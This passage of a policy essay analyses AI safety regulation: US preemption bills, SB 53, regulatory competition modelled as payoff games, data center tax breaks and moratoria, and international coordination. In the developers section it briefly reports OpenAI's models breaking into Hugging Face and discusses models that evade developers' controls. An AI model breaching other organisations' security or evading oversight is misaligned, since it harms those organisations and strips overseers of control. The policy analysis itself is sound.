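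Despite the order, state legislators had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than the year before, and the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding any money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump still needed a court or Congress to act.

That month a bipartisan group of representatives published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how people use the models.

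Unlike the moratoriums, the draft would replace the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that cover matters such as the security of their model weights and the risks of internal use. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so one lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, many times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

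A document from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main sponsors, describes the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized". State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. If a new danger appeared during the three years, states could not respond with their own rules on development.

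Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026, would keep stronger state rules. This would answer Carson's objection but leave developers some reason to move. If California's rules cost a developer $100 million a year and a federal minimum required $70 million of that spending everywhere, moving to a state without its own rule would save $30 million a year instead of $100 million. At the 8 percent discount rate used earlier, the present value of the saving would fall from $1.25 billion to $375 million.

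### Developers ask California for stronger rules

SB 53 did not require disclosure when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as cases where a model gets past another organisation's security controls and compromises its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models that evade a developer's own controls.

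Two years earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had argued that regulating models before they went on sale would make developers especially likely to leave. OpenAI has now asked California for more regulation at that stage, even though it has said the state should leave frontier models to the federal government. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for this if it thought any state rule on development would ruin California's AI industry.

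The request is weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have required more than monitoring. OpenAI may also have had other motives. It could expect legislators to act after such a public failure, and proposing a narrow rule might prevent a broader one. The same duty would apply to its American competitors.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order setting up a working group on how to strengthen California's AI safety laws, including whether to require a way to switch models off. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, Anthropic replied in a letter dated 15 October, proposing that independent evaluators report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if a catastrophe seemed likely in the near term. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the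 company or further work on it.

Outside auditors would also work inside the leading companies. Developers would pay for them through a state-run fund, so an auditor would not depend directly on the company it was checking. Anthropic agreed that developers should be able to shut down their models quickly, but warned that a law concerned only with shutdowns could give false comfort. Five days later, OpenAI sent recommendations that supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

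Anthropic's new request is a smaller change from its 2024 position than it first appears. In 2024 it worried that the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred might lead to overreach, but it would have allowed the state to act against imminent, catastrophic risks. It also expected that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, once developers knew more about which precautions worked, and it made the new request a little over two years later.

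A court order could still be expensive. In the earlier example, leaving the New Carlisle data center idle for a month cost $655 million, more than six times the assumed yearly cost of a safety plan. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic could use the chips for another model. Anthropic nevertheless proposed giving this power to California, a state it could leave without moving any data centers.

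## Competition and coordination between governments

A developer can weaken a safety rule without making a threat if governments already expect it to prefer lenient places. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen a rule one after another to attract or keep business, until they all have weaker rules than they would have chosen if business could not move. In a milder version, governments keep their existing rules, but competition discourages them from adopting stricter ones. The political scientist Gareth Porter described this pattern in pollution standards in 1999, writing of countries "stuck at the bottom".

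A strict jurisdiction can also lead others to tighten their rules. The American double-hull rule for tankers, for example, helped bring about an international one.

### When undercutting pays

Suppose countries A and B are the same size, and each gains benefits worth 5 a year from AI companies while both have a strict safety rule. If only one country relaxes its rule, business worth 3 moves there from the other. A lax rule also makes accidents more likely, so the result depends on how much harm accidents do and where.

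| Rules | Harm of 2, all at home | Harm of 4, all at home | Harm of 4, half of it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| Only A lax | A 6, B 2 | A 4, B 2 | A 6, B 0 |
| Both lax | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

If the harm is 2, A gains by relaxing its rule because it attracts business worth 3. B then does better by relaxing its rule too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Both countries end up with 3, although they could have had 5.

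If relaxing the rule causes a harm of 4 that falls entirely on the country that relaxes it, A's payoff would drop from 5 to 4 if it relaxed, so both countries keep their strict rules. But if half of that harm falls on the neighbour, A bears only 2 of it and gains by undercutting B. B then relaxes its rule too, and both countries' payoffs fall from 5 to 1.

A government has a reason to set weaker rules than other governments when the business it would attract is worth more than the harm to its own residents. That makes weaker rules less attractive for refineries, where an explosion mostly hurts people nearby, than for AI, where thieves could use a stolen model against people anywhere.

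The example also assumes that a lax rule attracts a lot of business, which is doubtful when the stricter rule costs companies as little as SB 53 does. In the New Carlisle example, a safety plan costing $100 million a year had a present value of $1.25 billion. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Texas exempts large data centers from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers. If three-quarters of New Carlisle's $39.3 billion cost is equipment, a similar exemption would save its owner about $1.8 billion, and more each time it replaced the chips. Opening two months sooner was worth another $1.3 billion.

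A government that wants a data center can therefore offer more through tax breaks and fast permits than through a weaker safety rule. If relaxing the rule attracted business worth only 0.5, A would keep it strict in all three cases. If B's rule applied to products sold in B, the developer would have to follow it wherever it did its work, so A would attract little business by relaxing its own rule. This is the Brussels effect, and it removes much of the reason for governments to undercut each other's safety rules.

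### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with three main steps. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. The government then either tolerates any evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company that still finds the rule too costly can withdraw from the market.

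The United States restricted chip exports to China, Chinese companies rented the same chips in Malaysia, and in November 2026 the US government extended its rule to data centers abroad. The EU, by contrast, wrote its AI Act to cover foreign providers from the start.

When many governments play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What governments do | When it is likely |
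|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Keep their own rules and accept some evasion | Complying is cheap, and companies lose little by adapting to each country |
| International harmonisation | Agree on common rules or accept each other's | Differences between rules have become too expensive |
| Unilateral imposition | Follow, in effect, the rule of one large market | Making separate versions costs companies more than following the strictest rule |
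| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Governments see AI as central to national security or identity |

Writing in 2025, they expected mostly fragmentation, with cooperation in the few areas where it brought clear economic benefits. They thought President Trump's removal of Biden-era safety measures and the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws might encourage companies to move to the United States. The Senate then removed the moratorium and three states passed safety laws, so the country became less lenient than those moves had suggested.

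*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that tolerates evasion lets companies exploit lenient rules elsewhere. If every government extends its own law instead, companies may need a different product for each country. The article predicts some pressure for agreements among clubs of countries with similar interests.

### Tax breaks for data centers

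American states have competed for data centers largely through tax breaks. Robinson counts 38 to 40 states that offer them on items such as servers, cooling equipment and electricity. Virginia's exemption costs it about $1.6 billion a year, and Georgia's cost $2.5 billion in 2026. When nearly every state offers a similar exemption, none gains much of an advantage, but a state that ends its own may lose the next project. Each state therefore has a reason to keep its exemption, even though they would all be better off without them, as in the first column of the payoff table.

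Several states nonetheless moved to limit their data center tax breaks in 2026. Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Companies clearly valued the exemption, since they rushed to apply before the freeze took effect (Focal News, *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks*, 2026). Illinois put future tax breaks on hold (Raju, *Future data center tax breaks on hold*, 2026), and Maryland's governor signalled an end to that state's exemptions (Sowers, *Maryland moves against data centers*, 2026).

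Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing a tax exemption could raise a data center's costs by 7 percent or more. For a site like New Carlisle, that is about $2.8 billion, more than twice the present value of the assumed safety plan.

On 30 November Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, proposed ending the state's last exemption and adding data center rules on electricity, water and disclosure. The legislature still has to approve the plan. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that a similar bill failed earlier in the year after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. State Senator Drew MacEwen objected that the new plan signals to companies that "business is not welcome here".

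### Governments that turn data centers away

Other governments tried to pause new data centers. In July 2026 New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, which will last up to a year while the state writes new rules (ABC7, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). It covers sites that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved an 18-month pause in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

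Texas, where OpenAI has some of its largest sites, then ordered a pause too. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the pause could delay a fifth of planned American data centers. Texas regulators still took 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026).

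At the beginning of November, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen still considered a long freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American datacenter construction (*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). A freeze would mainly have threatened sites due in 2028, because builders had already started on about three-quarters of the leading states' capacity due in 2027.

Local bans are far more numerous but have had less effect than their number suggests. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which only 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in places with a moratorium faced a likely delay. The count leaves out the Texas pause. Many local bans apply where nobody had planned to build. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, banned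 very large data centers in November without having received an application for one.

Refusing a particular project has a more direct effect. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects represented about $64 billion of planned investment.

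The officials behind these decisions worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not about what an AI model might do. Their decisions are weak evidence of how governments would compete over safety frameworks, but they show that a government will give up a large investment when its own voters would suffer the harm. By early November, Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centers and chosen tighter control in 46. A safety framework mostly protects people who live elsewhere, so fewer local people defend it.

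These refusals could also push more computing abroad than safety laws do. In the earlier example, a foreign site that opened just over three months sooner was the better choice even without an American safety rule. A one-year moratorium causes a much longer delay, although a company will usually look for a site in another state first.

### The Gulf, Britain and Europe

Gulf governments have competed for AI companies by offering electricity, capital and speed. The largest example is the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. MGX, a fund backed by the emirate, has also invested in OpenAI. In a May 2025 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centers at least as large as those it hosted, and to keep American chips from reaching other countries. Since late 2023, sellers have also needed an American licence to send advanced chips to much of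 the Middle East. These American conditions mainly concerned investment and security rather than how developers test their models.

Britain came closer to competing on the rules themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how ministers presented leaving the EU as a chance to take a "pro-innovation" path. The government asked existing regulators to supervise uses of AI with a light touch and did not regulate how AI was developed. But in 2023 Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced models, but had not done so when the paper was written.

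The EU's postponement of AI Act duties is the clearest case of competition affecting rules already in force. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

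Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the EU's delay of some AI Act rules, but argues that the delay mostly bought time. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which are the rules most like a safety plan. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the EU's powers to enforce those duties still took effect in August 2026.

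Austria tried to use Europe's legal system to attract Anthropic. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Anthropic could not sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to the European Commission proposing that Anthropic establish itself in the EU. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and a suitable set of values.

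The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Pröll did not explain how Europe could host Anthropic and that the company had not immediately responded. The United States lifted its ban within weeks, and Anthropic remains in San Francisco.

Pröll was offering protection from sudden government orders, which is different from offering strict safety rules. Still, a company about to spend billions of dollars may prefer a demanding rule it can plan for to a lenient one that officials might change suddenly. According to The Recursive, this appeal is limited because a company that moved to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud services. The US government could pressure the company by restricting either one.

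### Ways to narrow the gap

If half the harm crosses the border, two countries that agree to stay strict get 5 each instead of 1. But compared with keeping the agreement, A would gain 1 for each year it quietly relaxed its rule without B noticing, and lose 4 a year once B noticed and did the same. An agreement is therefore much more likely to last if each side can quickly see what the other is doing.

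States can match their laws without a treaty. New York copied much of California's law, so a developer now gains little by choosing one state over the other. States can also match at the weaker level, as New York did when it gave up its ban on releasing dangerous models. Enforcement is much harder to compare than statutes. States would need to share incident reports and audit results to find out whether one of them was ignoring violations.

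European privacy law shows that countries can enforce the same law differently. Ireland supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that those companies captured the Irish regulator. The regulator had not wanted to fine Meta over data transfers, but in 2023 the board of European privacy regulators ordered it to, and the fine came to €1.2 billion.

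A minimum standard, such as the proposed US federal one, stops governments from competing by weakening their rules below a set level. It has an effect only if it is stricter than the most lenient government's existing rules. A central authority needs to inspect regulators as well as developers.

A badly aimed minimum safety standard can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose their combined work would reach a safety level of 10 without regulation. If the government requires the specialist to reach at least 8, the developer may do less safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up any shortfall. The specialist then brings the product up to 8 and stops. Governments that regulate the use of AI but not its development,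 as Britain does, run this risk. In the same game, a well-aimed minimum can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

Under **mutual recognition**, each government accepts the other's approval, so a developer goes through one examination instead of two. OpenAI proposed a one-way version to California, in which the state would treat developers as compliant if they had joined the European code. Lancieri and colleagues mention merger review, where competition authorities brought their rules closer together because one country's refusal could block a large international deal.

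Recognition requires more trust than the other arrangements because the foreign government does not examine the developer. Its officials would instead have to judge the home regulator, as the EU does for its airline list, and assess whether that regulator could examine unreleased models. They would also need the power to withdraw recognition if the regulator left inspections to others, as the Deepwater Horizon's flag state did.

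**Conditions on chip supply** could influence governments that don't want to join an agreement. The United States could license chip exports only to countries that require safety frameworks, much as the Basel Convention allows hazardous waste shipments only with written consent. Amodei's plan for a slowdown combines cooperation among democracies with chip controls on China.

Inspectors could count the chips at a data center, measure signal delays to confirm the chips' location, and compare the operator's records with the site's electricity use. A training run large enough to fall under SB 53 would be hard to hide. But inspectors could not tell from the chips whether the developer had tested the model properly, so they would also need the developer's records and access to its staff.

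The supplier can't switch off chips it has already delivered, but it can refuse to send more. That is a serious threat while the world's AI compute more than triples each year, because most of the chips a country will want next year have not arrived yet. So far, the United States has mostly used this power to keep chips from China, not to persuade other countries to adopt safety-plan rules.
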